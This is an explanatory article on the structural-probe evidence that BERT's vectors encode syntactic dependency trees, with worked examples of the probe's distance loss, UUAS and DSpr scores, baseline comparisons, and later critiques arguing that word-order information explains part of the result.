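# Does BERT encode syntactic trees or word order? The structural-probe evidence and the objections to it

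## What would it mean for BERT to encode a tree instead of word order?

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. Given a sentence, it produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for each word, and other programs can use these vectors to classify a text or find the answer to a question in it. BERT learns by filling in blanks in ordinary English, without being given a grammar. Yet Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, reported that after one linear transformation the distances between BERT's vectors approximate distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. They took this as evidence that the geometry of the vectors contains whole syntax trees. Critics have since argued that word order, or the method itself, produces much of the result. The dispute depends partly on what BERT receives as input and partly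 on what people mean by "encode".

### From words to vectors

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and BERT had to predict what each had originally been. A blank marker replaced four out of five selected tokens, and the rest were either replaced with a random token or left unchanged. Because BERT might have to predict any word in the passage, it had to keep a usable vector for every word and not only for the blanks. In a second training task, BERT judged whether one passage really followed another.

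This procedure doesn't use a syntax tree, but there is reason to expect that one would help. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Manning's paper, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". A good guess about the next sentence is that the chef stocks up and goes back to the restaurant. A reader who latched on to the consecutive words "the store was out of food" would guess that the chef goes to another store.

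BERT is a stack of layers. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below and revises them by self-attention. For every word, it computes weights over all the words in the passage, to the left and to the right, and blends their vectors in those proportions. A small network then processes each word's vector separately. The output for one word at one layer is that word's contextual embedding. A word such as "keys" therefore has one BERT vector per layer, and all of them change with the sentence.

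Self-attention by itself takes no account of word order. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give the short proof. Stack the input vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and let P be a matrix that shuffles the rows. Shuffling the words shuffles the attention weights in the same way, and every other operation in a layer works on one row at a time, so for the whole model T

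T(PX) = P T(X).

Without position embeddings, reordering the words in BERT's input would only reorder its output vectors. BERT would give "keys" the same vector in "The keys to the cabinet rattle" and in "The cabinet to the keys rattle".

To represent word order, BERT adds a position vector to each token's own vector at the input, using a different one for each position up to 512. It also adds a segment vector that marks which of two passages the token belongs to. The position vectors start out random, and training adjusts them. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that a model can work out positions without such vectors if each word attends only to earlier words, but not if attention runs in both directions, as it does in BERT.

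Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) observed in *Open Sesame* that BERT's input vectors contain linear information but no hierarchical information, and that BERT cannot generate positional information that the input lacked. BERT must therefore construct any hierarchy in the later vectors. That seems right, although the input already contains what is needed to work out a tree, since any parser starts with only words and their order. The word "the", for example, is itself strong evidence that it belongs with a noun to its right.

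### One sentence and two distances

The tree in question is a dependency tree, in which each word except one, the root, depends on exactly one other word. Here is the tree for "The keys to the cabinet rattle", with each word indented under the word it depends on:

```
rattle
  keys
    The
    to
      cabinet
        the
```

The links follow the definitions for English in *Stanford typed dependencies manual* (de Marneffe and Manning, 2008). A subject depends on its verb (keys–rattle), an article on its noun (The–keys, the–cabinet), and a preposition on the word that its phrase modifies (keys–to). The noun after a preposition depends on the preposition (to–cabinet). Some of these links would differ under other annotation schemes.

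Tree distance is the number of links on the path between two words. Linear distance is how far apart they stand in the sentence, with neighbours at distance 1. The two measures can disagree badly:

| Word pair | Linear distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| keys, rattle | 4 | 1 |
| cabinet, rattle | 1 | 3 |
| to, cabinet | 2 | 1 |
| the (second), cabinet | 1 | 1 |
| the (second), rattle | 2 | 4 |

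The tree distances between all pairs of words in a sentence determine its tree, apart from the direction of the links, because joining every pair at distance 1 reconstructs it. A method that predicts distances can therefore count as a method for finding trees.

Researchers score such predictions against a correct answer, called the gold tree. To make one, human annotators usually mark up a corpus with nested phrases, and hand-written patterns then convert the phrases into dependency links, as the Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Dependencies* page describes.

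### Why linguists think grammar needs the tree

An English verb in the present tense takes its form from its subject, as in "the keys rattle" and "the key rattles". In the example sentence, the singular noun "cabinet" stands right beside the verb but doesn't affect its form. A noun like this, near the verb but not its subject, is called an attractor. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) explain in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* why agreement counts as evidence for hierarchy. Any number of words can come between subject and verb, so a rule based on a fixed distance will miss some subjects. A rule that the verb agrees with the most recent noun fails when that noun is an attractor that differs in number from the subject. The rule is simple in a tree, because the subject is always one link away from the verb.

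Ordinary text rarely shows whether a model uses a tree or word order, though. Linzen and colleagues trained one network to predict the verb's form from only the common nouns before it, in order. It was wrong in only 4.2% of cases from Wikipedia. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, differing in number from the subject, the error rate rose to 46.4%. A model can thus look grammatical on average while following a crude rule that only harder sentences reveal. Even "The keys to the cabinet rattle" doesn't rule out every word-order rule, since "agree with the first noun" also gives the right verb.

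*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) illustrates Noam Chomsky's argument about how English forms questions. At least two rules would turn "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?". One moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front, and the other moves the main verb's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle". Moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", while moving the main verb's auxiliary produces the correct "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?".

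Children consistently settle on the hierarchical rule. Chomsky held that they may never hear the sentences that would rule out the linear one, and concluded that the preference is innate. According to *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020), this conclusion assumes that the language children hear favours neither rule. McCoy and colleagues list the main replies: Pullum and Scholz disputed that children never hear these sentences, and Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier showed that a learner given both a linear and a hierarchical grammar will choose the hierarchical one, even without a built-in ban on the other.

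The adult English rule refers to main clauses and subjects, not to first and second words, and this matters more for BERT than the dispute over innateness. Some linguists make a much stronger claim. Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues argue in *Structures, Not Strings* that syntax makes no use of linear order, and that order is probably a by-product of having to speak or sign. The usage-based linguists they criticise give hierarchy a far smaller role. Agreement and question formation are good places to look for a difference between trees and word order, whichever side is right.

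A network trained on a hierarchical language won't necessarily learn the hierarchy. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, on text of the kind and amount that children hear. The networks learned the surface statistics well, but their behavior on yes/no questions was more consistent with the incorrect linear rule. Researchers still run this kind of test. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025), each task has 100,000 training examples that fit both rules and 10,000 test examples that fit only the hierarchical one.

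### What a probe can establish

Those tests all measure a model's behavior, whereas a probe examines its vectors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual method. Researchers run sentences with known grammatical labels through the model, record the vectors at one layer, and train a second, usually much smaller model to predict the labels from those vectors, while the language model stays frozen. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information that correlates with the labels. The structural probe is a single linear map trained in this way to predict tree distance.

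*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that although researchers want to know whether a model has learned some phenomenon, a good probe score shows only that the model encodes it in a form that particular probe can extract. The statement that BERT encodes syntactic trees could mean any of three things, and the literature often switches between them.

The weakest claim is that tree information is decodable, meaning that some procedure recovers the tree from the vectors. This is easy to satisfy because BERT's input vectors already specify which words occur and in what order, and a person needs nothing else to draw the tree. A powerful enough probe given all of a sentence's input vectors could learn to parse the sentence from scratch and would score well, even though those vectors contain no hierarchy by construction. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by giving their probe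 only one word's vector at a time, so that it could not work out the relations among words.

A stronger claim is that the vectors are organised like a tree. The vector for "rattle" would be close to that of "keys" and further from that of "cabinet", and similar relations would hold across sentences under the same measure of distance. Hewitt and Manning looked for this kind of organisation. Their blog post begins with a thought experiment in which the raw distances between a network's word vectors equal the tree distances, which would be fairly convincing evidence. They then relax the requirement, reasoning that the vectors must hold much besides syntax, and ask only that some linear map recover the tree distances. A linear map leaves the probe far less room to do the parsing itself, but researchers still have to fit the map to gold trees, and much of the later criticism starts from that fitting.

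The final claim, that BERT *uses* the tree, is causal. It is true if changing the tree information in the vectors would change the model's predictions in the way grammar requires. Even if a probe finds the keys–rattle link every time, BERT could give "rattle" a higher probability than "rattles" without using that link, for example by matching the verb to the first noun. Millière points to experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's vectors and measured how much its predictions worsened. How easily a probe could read a property was an unreliable guide to how much the model depended on it.

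If BERT's vectors are organised like a tree, the tree can be decoded from them, but BERT may not use it. BERT could also use a tree stored in a form that no linear map can recover, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the tree is absent.

### Order and hierarchy in the same vectors

BERT could encode both a syntactic tree and word order. A vector of 768 numbers has room for a word's position in the sentence and its position in the tree, and both are useful for filling in blanks in English text.

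The balance appears to shift from layer to layer. Lin and colleagues trained probes to identify each token from the second to the ninth in a sentence. The probes were nearly perfect in layers 1 to 3 of BERT-base, but from layer 4 onwards their accuracy fell sharply for the later positions. On a separate task, finding the main clause's auxiliary in sentences like the one about the walrus, accuracy was near-perfect from layer 4 to layer 11. Lin and colleagues describe this as a switch from positional to hierarchical encoding, which is perhaps too strong. Scores at every layer stayed above those for input vectors without their position component, so some positional information remains. The test also covers only a word's position counted from the start of the sentence. Two vectors could lose that information and still encode the distance between their words, which is what competes with tree distance.

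Other studies agree on roughly where syntax is easiest to find. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports a wide consensus on the middle layers, and notes that Hewitt and Manning had the most success recovering syntax from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found that, in the aggregate, the layers resolve different kinds of structure in a consistent order. That order may not hold for individual sentences, where higher-level information can help settle lower-level decisions such as a word's part of speech.

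Even at a single layer, telling the two kinds of information apart is harder than the comparison of "keys" and "cabinet" suggests. The example sentence has 15 pairs of words. For 11 of them, the tree distance and the linear distance differ by at most one step, and the other four pairs all include "rattle". A layer that encoded only word order would therefore look fairly tree-like on most of this sentence, and only a few pairs could show that it wasn't encoding the tree.

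## How does the structural probe work, and what did it find in BERT?

The structural probe's linear map is a matrix called B. It is the probe's only adjustable part, and much of the later argument about the probe concerns what B can and can't do.

### One matrix for every sentence

Write h_i for the contextual embedding of the i-th word in a sentence, at whichever layer is under study. Multiplying it by B gives a new vector, Bh_i. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference between their new vectors:

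d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of the vector B(h_i − h_j). Squared distance worked better in practice than plain distance, but Hewitt and Manning left the reason open.

B can stretch some directions of the original space and shrink others to zero. The vectors for "cabinet" and "rattle" may differ in many directions related to furniture and noise, and a suitable B would remove those and keep the ones that reflect syntax. B can do little else. The prediction for a pair of words depends only on their two vectors, so any information it uses about the words in between must already be in those vectors.

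To find B, Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text with human annotation, and took their gold trees from it in the Stanford Dependencies scheme. They ran each sentence through the frozen language model and adjusted B to make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

Here s ranges over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in s, and d_T is tree distance. The inner sum adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and correct distances (an L1 loss). Dividing by |s|², the number of ordered word pairs including each word paired with itself, stops long sentences from dominating.

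Hewitt and Manning trained the probe with the Adam optimiser, in batches of 20 sentences, for at most 40 passes over the data. Whenever the error on separate development sentences failed to reach a new low, they restarted the optimiser with steps a tenth of the size. BERT splits some words into pieces, and they represented each of these words by the average of its pieces' vectors. Because of this averaging, they regard their scores as a lower bound on BERT's performance.

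In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) count 800,466 links between words in the standard training sections, excluding punctuation. The main 2019 results use a square matrix B, which has 768 × 768 = 589,824 parameters for BERT-base. Vigneaux and colleagues keep only 64 output dimensions, since the 2019 experiments showed no gain in parsing accuracy beyond 64 or 128. The method has otherwise hardly changed. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses the same distance and the same kind of loss, but trains on a different treebank.

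The same matrix B has to work for every sentence, including test sentences not used in training. If each sentence had its own matrix, the probe could "find" a random tree as easily as the gold one, because some matrix can almost always arrange a few dozen vectors in 768 dimensions into any tree. A single matrix that works on new sentences captures a regularity of the whole space. Hewitt and Manning compare this regularity to the older finding that analogies between words appear as offsets between their vectors.

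### From distances to a tree

Here is how the probe would handle "The keys to the cabinet rattle". Each cell gives the tree distance, then a predicted distance. The predictions are made up for illustration.

| | keys | to | the | cabinet | rattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 / 0.9 | 2 / 1.9 | 4 / 3.1 | 3 / 3.0 | 2 / 2.4 |
| keys | | 1 / 1.0 | 3 / 2.3 | 2 / 2.2 | 1 / 1.3 |
| to | | | 2 / 1.2 | 1 / 1.4 | 2 / 2.2 |
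| the | | | | 1 / 0.8 | 4 / 3.3 |
| cabinet | | | | | 3 / 2.6 |

The errors over the 15 pairs add up to 5.4. Counting each pair in both orders doubles this to 10.8, and dividing by 6² gives the sentence a loss of 0.30.

The predicted distances are not whole numbers, so joining the pairs at distance 1 no longer gives the tree. Hewitt and Manning take the minimum spanning tree instead, the set of links that joins all the words at the lowest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes building it with Prim's algorithm, which starts from any word and keeps adding the closest word that is not yet in the tree. Starting from "keys", the steps are:

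1. Link keys–The (0.9).
2. Link keys–to (1.0).
3. Link to–the (1.2), which is slightly shorter than keys–rattle (1.3).
4. Link the–cabinet (0.8).
5. Link keys–rattle (1.3).

Four of these five links are in the gold tree. The exception is to–the, where the gold tree has to–cabinet. UUAS is the share of gold links that the predicted tree contains, so the sentence scores 80%. The word chain, which links each word to the next, gets three links right (The–keys, keys–to and the–cabinet) and scores 60%. In this made-up case, the probe's wrong link joins two neighbouring words, as the word chain does, but its link between the verb and its subject is correct.

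DSpr uses all the distances, not only the short ones. For each word, it computes Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted distances to the other words and the tree distances. A value of 1 means the two orderings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In order of tree distance from "rattle", the other words are "keys", then "The" and "to" (tied), then "cabinet", then the second "the". The illustrative predictions give nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.97. Linear distance from "rattle" gives −0.72, because the words closest to it in the sentence are the furthest from it in the tree. Hewitt and Manning average the correlations over sentences of the same length, then average the results for lengths from 5 to 50 words.

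The probe is trained to match exact tree distances, but both measures depend only on the order of the predicted distances. Hewitt and Manning point out in their appendix that taking the square root of every prediction would change neither the spanning tree nor the rankings. In the example, a keys–rattle distance of 1.3 scores as well as one of 1.0, as long as the order of the distances stays the same.

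UUAS and DSpr can also change independently. Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, fine-tuned BERT-base (continued its training on a specific task) and applied the probe at different points during that training. When the task was semantic role labeling (working out who did what to whom), UUAS fell by about 12 points at the start, while DSpr stayed stable. A modest change in a few short distances can swap one link in the predicted tree for another while barely affecting the overall ranking of distances.

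### Depth and the direction of links

Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe, with its own B, to predict each word's depth. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root. The probe predicts it from that word's vector alone, as the squared length of Bh_i. The training is the same except that the sum runs over words instead of pairs, so it is divided by |s| instead of |s|².

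In the example, "rattle" has depth 0, "keys" 1, "The" and "to" 2, "cabinet" 3 and the second "the" 4. When two words are linked, the deeper one depends on the other, so "keys" depends on "rattle".

Combining the two probes doesn't always produce a valid dependency tree, because nothing in the training forces their matrices to agree. Suppose the depth probe ranks all six words correctly, and we combine its ranking with the spanning tree above, which has one wrong link. That tree links the second "the" to both "to" and "cabinet". Since "the" is deeper than either, it would depend on both, which a dependency tree doesn't allow.

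Hewitt and Manning scored depth on its own, so such conflicts didn't affect their results. They report the percentage of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root, and the rank correlation between predicted and true depth (norm Spearman, or NSpr), which they average over sentence lengths in the same way as DSpr.

As *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension* points out, "found" and "walked" have the same gold depth when they fill the same place in the same structure. Their depths can differ when derived from BERT's vectors, because the vectors differ. NSpr counts such a difference as error if it changes the depth ranking. But the study's aim was to follow how the brain builds up the structure of a spoken sentence, which called for measures that vary with the particular words.

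### The scores

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT alongside ELMo, an earlier language model. ELMo first gives each word a vector that depends only on its spelling. It then passes these vectors through recurrent layers, which process the sentence one word at a time in both directions, carrying information from each word to the next. The first four rows are baselines.

| Vectors | UUAS | DSpr | Root found (%) | NSpr |
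|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word chain (no vectors) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Distance-weighted averages of those | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on top of those | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
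| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

In a sentence with 20 links, BERT-base's score equals about 16 correct links, compared with roughly 10 for the word chain. BERT-large does a little better than BERT-base on every measure, and BERT-base does better than ELMo on all but NSpr, where they tie. BERT's lead over ELMo is small given how different their architectures are. Hewitt and Manning developed their hypotheses on recurrent models like ELMo and applied them to BERT unchanged, so they probably did not shape the method to suit BERT.

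Their blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, shows the predicted distances from layer 16 of BERT-large for four sentences with increasing numbers of attractors, here plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The predicted distance between the subject and the verb stayed small in all four. The trees were otherwise imperfect, and linked the word "the" to a verb, which no parser would do. Since BERT's input includes the verb's form, it might simply match the verb to a noun of the same number. To check this, the post also includes an ungrammatical sentence, with a plural verb for a singular subject, and the pattern remains largely the same. So few sentences can only suggest an answer, and the post leaves a comprehensive study to future work.

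### What the baselines were meant to rule out

A high score would mean little if B could produce trees from any reasonable set of vectors. Hewitt and Manning therefore wanted baselines that contain information useful to a parser but can't themselves parse.

The word chain uses only word order, so any model that encodes the positions of words should be able to match its score of 48.9. Only the part of a score above that could be evidence of trees. The chain is nearly useless for predicting depth because it makes each word depend on the one before it. This always makes the first word the root, and English sentences rarely start with their root.

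ELMo's context-free vectors give the probe each word's identity but not its position or neighbours. Hewitt and Manning expected to find no trees in them, and the UUAS of 26.8 is well below that of the chain. Part of the reason is that if "the" occurs twice in a sentence with the same spelling, both occurrences have the same vector. Their predicted distance is then zero for every B, so the spanning tree links them.

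These vectors do much better on depth, and identify the root in 54.3% of sentences. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues note that the root is usually a verb. A context-free vector can indicate that a word is probably a verb, so a good part of the depth result can be obtained from vocabulary alone.

The distance-weighted averages add context by replacing each word's vector with a weighted average over the whole sentence, in which a word at linear distance d has weight 1/2^d. A word's neighbours count half as much as the word itself, and the next words a quarter. Neighbouring words then have similar averages, so the nearest vectors tend to belong to the nearest words, and it's not surprising that the UUAS of 51.7 is close to the chain's. The depth scores don't change.

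The strongest baseline is an untrained recurrent layer, the same size as ELMo's but with random weights. It mixes information from the whole sentence into each vector but has learned nothing about language. It reached a UUAS of 59.8, almost 11 points above the chain. Hewitt and Manning inspected its trees and found mostly simple departures from a chain.

From these results they concluded that the probe can't simply "learn to parse" on top of any informative representation. If it could, it should have done so with the untrained layer, whose vectors contain the words and traces of their surroundings. The best support is the gap between that layer (59.8) and ELMo's first layer (77.0). The two layers have the same capacity but differ in training, so the 17-point gap comes from training on ordinary text, without any trees.

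Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found similar evidence for BERT. They kept the probing method fixed and changed only the model, by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning on parsing raised the scores, while fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging lowered them. The score therefore depends on BERT's vectors, not just on what B can learn from the treebank.

However, the trained vectors might contain simpler information than a tree, such as each word's part of speech and position, in a form that B can turn into tree-like distances. The table doesn't rule this out, because none of its baselines has that information without a tree. It also doesn't include a BERT with random weights, so the matched comparison exists only for ELMo. On DSpr, the untrained layer scores 0.73, which is slightly closer to BERT-base (0.85) than to the word chain (0.58).

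### From layer to layer

Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for each layer and found clear differences between layers. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues used layer 7 of BERT-base because it had performed best in 2019. Of the two BERT-large layers in the table, layer 15 has the higher UUAS, but layer 16 is ahead on the other three measures, so which one counts as "the syntactic layer" depends a little on the measure. Vigneaux and colleagues reran the probe on BERT-base and got a UUAS of 0.815 on development data. They also probed the vectors halfway through each layer and found the peak inside layer 8, between its attention step and the small network that follows.

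Scores fall again towards the top of the network. *A Primer in BERTology* describes the final layers as the most specific to BERT's blank-filling task, so a lower score there need not mean that BERT has discarded the tree. *Derivational Probing* reports no decline, but it probed a weighted average of the vectors from each layer and all the layers below it, so the middle layers still contributed to the scores at the top.

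That study also examined which links the probe recovers in earlier layers. It used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and treated an automatic parser's output as the correct trees. For each kind of link, it computed an "expected layer", the average layer number weighted by how much the UUAS rose at each layer. Links inside a subject, an object or a prepositional phrase had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. *Derivational Probing* concludes that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. But links inside a phrase also tend to join words that are close together, so recovering links in order of distance, nearest first, would produce much the same pattern.

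### The claim and its later versions

Hewitt and Manning report in their 2019 abstract that suitable linear maps exist for ELMo and BERT but not for the baselines. They take this as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". "Entire" refers to testing for the whole tree at once, which earlier methods didn't do. It doesn't mean that the recovered trees are free of errors, and none of the four measures counts fully correct trees. If errors occurred independently across links at BERT-base's rate, only about 1% of sentences with 20 links would have a fully correct tree. Errors probably cluster, so the true share is likely to be higher, but the trees for most long sentences must still contain errors.

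The paper also limits its claim in ways that readers often leave out. Reviewers had pointed out that one could probe for something simpler, such as which word each word depends on. Hewitt and Manning agreed, and added that a deep-network probe would almost certainly parse more accurately than theirs. They chose instead to test only an "extremely strict" notion of syntactic knowledge, in which a single distance measure must fit every pair of words. Their evidence also comes from English and one annotation scheme, and they assume that capturing most of that scheme implies an understanding of English syntax.

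One reason for preferring distances was that linguists disagree about some links. Suppose BERT treated "cabinet" as the main word of "to the cabinet" and attached it directly to "keys". No distance in the example would change by more than one step, so the tree would keep its overall shape, but UUAS would mark one of the five links as wrong. A UUAS below 100 can therefore include differences of convention as well as real mistakes.

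Later papers often leave out the original paper's hedge. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues write that the probe "shows" that entire syntax trees are embedded in BERT's geometry, and *Derivational Probing* says that it "revealed" full trees. The original paper's wording is partly responsible, since the abstract refers to evidence but the closing summary uses "demonstrate". The blog post is more cautious and calls the geometry of English parse trees "approximately discoverable" in the geometry of the models.

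Other papers have described the results more accurately. Vigneaux and colleagues say that probes recovered dependency trees "with a reasonable degree of success". *A Primer in BERTology* reports that the learned maps successfully recovered syntactic dependencies from BERT's vectors, but cautions that such probes are designed to find gold-standard structures and add some extra knowledge.

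## How much of the probe's success can word order explain?

The word chain contains nearly half of the gold links, so BERT-base's score of 79.8 includes many links that are also in the chain. The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many of the probe's correct links are not in the chain, and later studies have examined the probe's accuracy link by link.

### A minimum for the longer links

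The word chain links every pair of neighbouring words and nothing else, so its UUAS of 48.9 means that 48.9% of gold links join neighbours and the other 51.1% join words further apart. The probe on BERT-base scores 79.8. Even if it found every link between neighbours, the remaining 30.9 points must come from longer links, so it recovered at least 30.9/51.1, or about 60%, of those.

The same calculation works for any set of vectors with a score above the chain's:

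| Vectors | UUAS | Longer links recovered, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 21% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 55% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 60% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 66% |

The true figures could be well above these minimums. If the probe on the untrained layer had found only 80% of the links between neighbours, it would have needed about 40% of the longer links to score 59.8. But its trees were mostly simple departures from a chain, which suggests that it found closer to 21% of the longer links.

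Hewitt and Manning ignore punctuation when they compute UUAS, so two words with only a comma between them may count as neighbours. Vigneaux and colleagues mention that the evaluation also adds a few links to bridge the gaps that removing punctuation leaves in a tree. The 60% therefore refers to links that the word chain misses, which differ slightly from links between words that are separated in the original text.

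The word chain is also a very simple use of word order. The rule "link 'the' to the next noun" would correctly join the first and last words of "the old brass keys", three places apart, using only word order and parts of speech. A collection of such rules could recover many longer links without representing the whole tree. So the calculation shows that the word chain can't explain BERT's score, but more complex word-order rules still might.

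### Closer to the gold tree or to the chain?

Another approach is to score each recovered tree against both the syntactic tree and the word chain. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. They trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch. The models are Transformers like BERT, but they learn from sound recordings instead of text. For the structural probe, the researchers used 2,406 audiobook sentences, averaging about 11 words, and treated an automatic parser's trees as correct.

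In all the speech-trained models, the recovered trees ended up closer to the parser's trees than to the word chain. A comparison model trained on environmental sounds, without speech, produced trees that looked more like chains, even though its probe was trained on the same sentences and the same parser trees. The method therefore seems to produce chain-like trees when the vectors contain little about grammar. In one of the speech models, the syntax score overtook that of the environmental-sound model only after about 50,000 training steps.

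The 2019 totals are enough to show that BERT-base's trees are, on average, closer to the gold trees than to the chain. All three have the same number of links, and BERT-base's trees share 79.8% of theirs with the gold trees. At most 48.9% of BERT-base's links can be both correct and between neighbours. Even if the 20.2% that are wrong also joined neighbours, its trees would share no more than 69.1% of their links with the chain. The same calculation can't show this for the untrained recurrent layer, whose trees could share up to 89.1% of their links with the chain.

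### What a word's vector contains about its neighbours

BERT's vectors contain more about word order than a word's position. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, gave a small network the BERT-base vector of a single word and trained it to name a nearby word. The network had about 43,000 training examples and had to choose from 8,282 words. Working from BERT's input vectors, it was right only 6% to 12% of the time. Later layers gave much better results:

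| Word to name | Best accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% | 3 |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 2 |
| Two places away | 24.2% | 6 |
| Three places away | 14.7% | 5 |

Kunz and Kuhlmann regard these figures as conservative because predicting "key" when the neighbour is "keys" counts as an error, even though it would be almost as useful as the right answer for many purposes.

They then propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe may learn its task just by reading the identities of the neighbouring words off each vector, without using any stored syntax. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that earlier studies couldn't. Even Lin and colleagues' precaution of giving the probe one vector at a time isn't enough, because that vector already contains a lot of information about the surrounding sentence.

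Hewitt and Manning's untrained layer is a better control because it also mixes context into each vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that a trained model might beat it simply by making the surrounding words easier to recover. Neighboring words are easier to recover from BERT than from ELMo, whose best layer gives about 44% accuracy for both the next word and the previous one. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that this could be why BERT does better on syntax. It could also explain why syntax probes do best in BERT's middle layers, where words two or three places away are easiest to recover.

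In its broadest form, the context-only hypothesis is almost impossible to reject, because any parser works out the tree from the words and their order. The important question is how much of that work the probe does. Kunz and Kuhlmann's network had a hidden layer of 64 units, so it could combine features in ways that the structural probe's linear map can't. The linear map could perhaps use a record of the next word to place two neighbours close together. It's much harder to see how it could do the same for a verb and its subject ten words apart, when even the word three places away can be recovered only about 15% of the time.

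Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested the idea that limiting a probe's training makes it a better detector of stored structure. They trained small networks to predict whether one word depends on another. If layer 6 of BERT-base stored the answer in an easily readable form, its advantage over the input vectors should have been greatest with very few examples. But the input vectors did better with up to 512 examples, and layer 6 did better only with more. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the networks first learn to use simple clues, such as the word "the", which are clearer in the input vectors. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a probe's success with little data. It applies less to the structural probe, which is a different kind of model and trains on hundreds of thousands of links.

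### Accuracy at each distance

If the structural probe depended heavily on nearby words, its accuracy should fall as linked words get further apart. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found this drop in accuracy. They probed layer 16 of BERT-large and of two newer, much larger left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They also tested the Polar Probe, an extension of the structural probe in which the angle between two words' vectors indicates the type and direction of their link.

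Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probes on 11,827 sentences from the web, annotated in the Universal Dependencies scheme. They then checked which gold links the probes recovered, both in new sentences of the same kind and in 80,000 artificial ones. The artificial sentences let them change one property at a time:

| Construction | Example | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Distance, without another noun |
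| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance and number of attractors |
| Centre-embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Clauses inside clauses |
| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, at a constant distance |

On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy fell as the two words got farther apart in the sentence and as the head, the word that the other one depends on, got deeper in the tree. For heads at depth 10, the trained probes were about as accurate as distances between the raw vectors, which use no linear map. How predictable the two words were in their context made little difference, which counts against the idea that the probes mainly recognise familiar word combinations.

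Distance lowers accuracy even when there is no other noun to confuse with the subject. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb by three words, accuracy fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In centre-embedded sentences, the subject and verb of the innermost clause are always neighbours ("fox protects"), but the probes found this link less often when more clauses surrounded it. Within a single sentence, though, inner links scored better than outer ones, even though they are deeper in the tree. In the example, "fox" is next to "protects", while "mouse" is nine words from "moves". Depth therefore makes a link somewhat harder to find, but the distance between the words has a larger effect. For the innermost link, the raw vectors did as well as the trained probes, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to the two words being adjacent.

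In the most awkward result, the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both the subject and the attractor in sentences with just one prepositional phrase, similar to "The keys to the cabinet rattle", where "cabinet" is the attractor. In Universal Dependencies, "to" depends on "cabinet", which depends on "keys". If the probe links "rattle" to both nouns, it can't also link "keys" to "cabinet", because the three links would form a loop, which a tree can't contain. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the link between the preposition and its noun suffers too.

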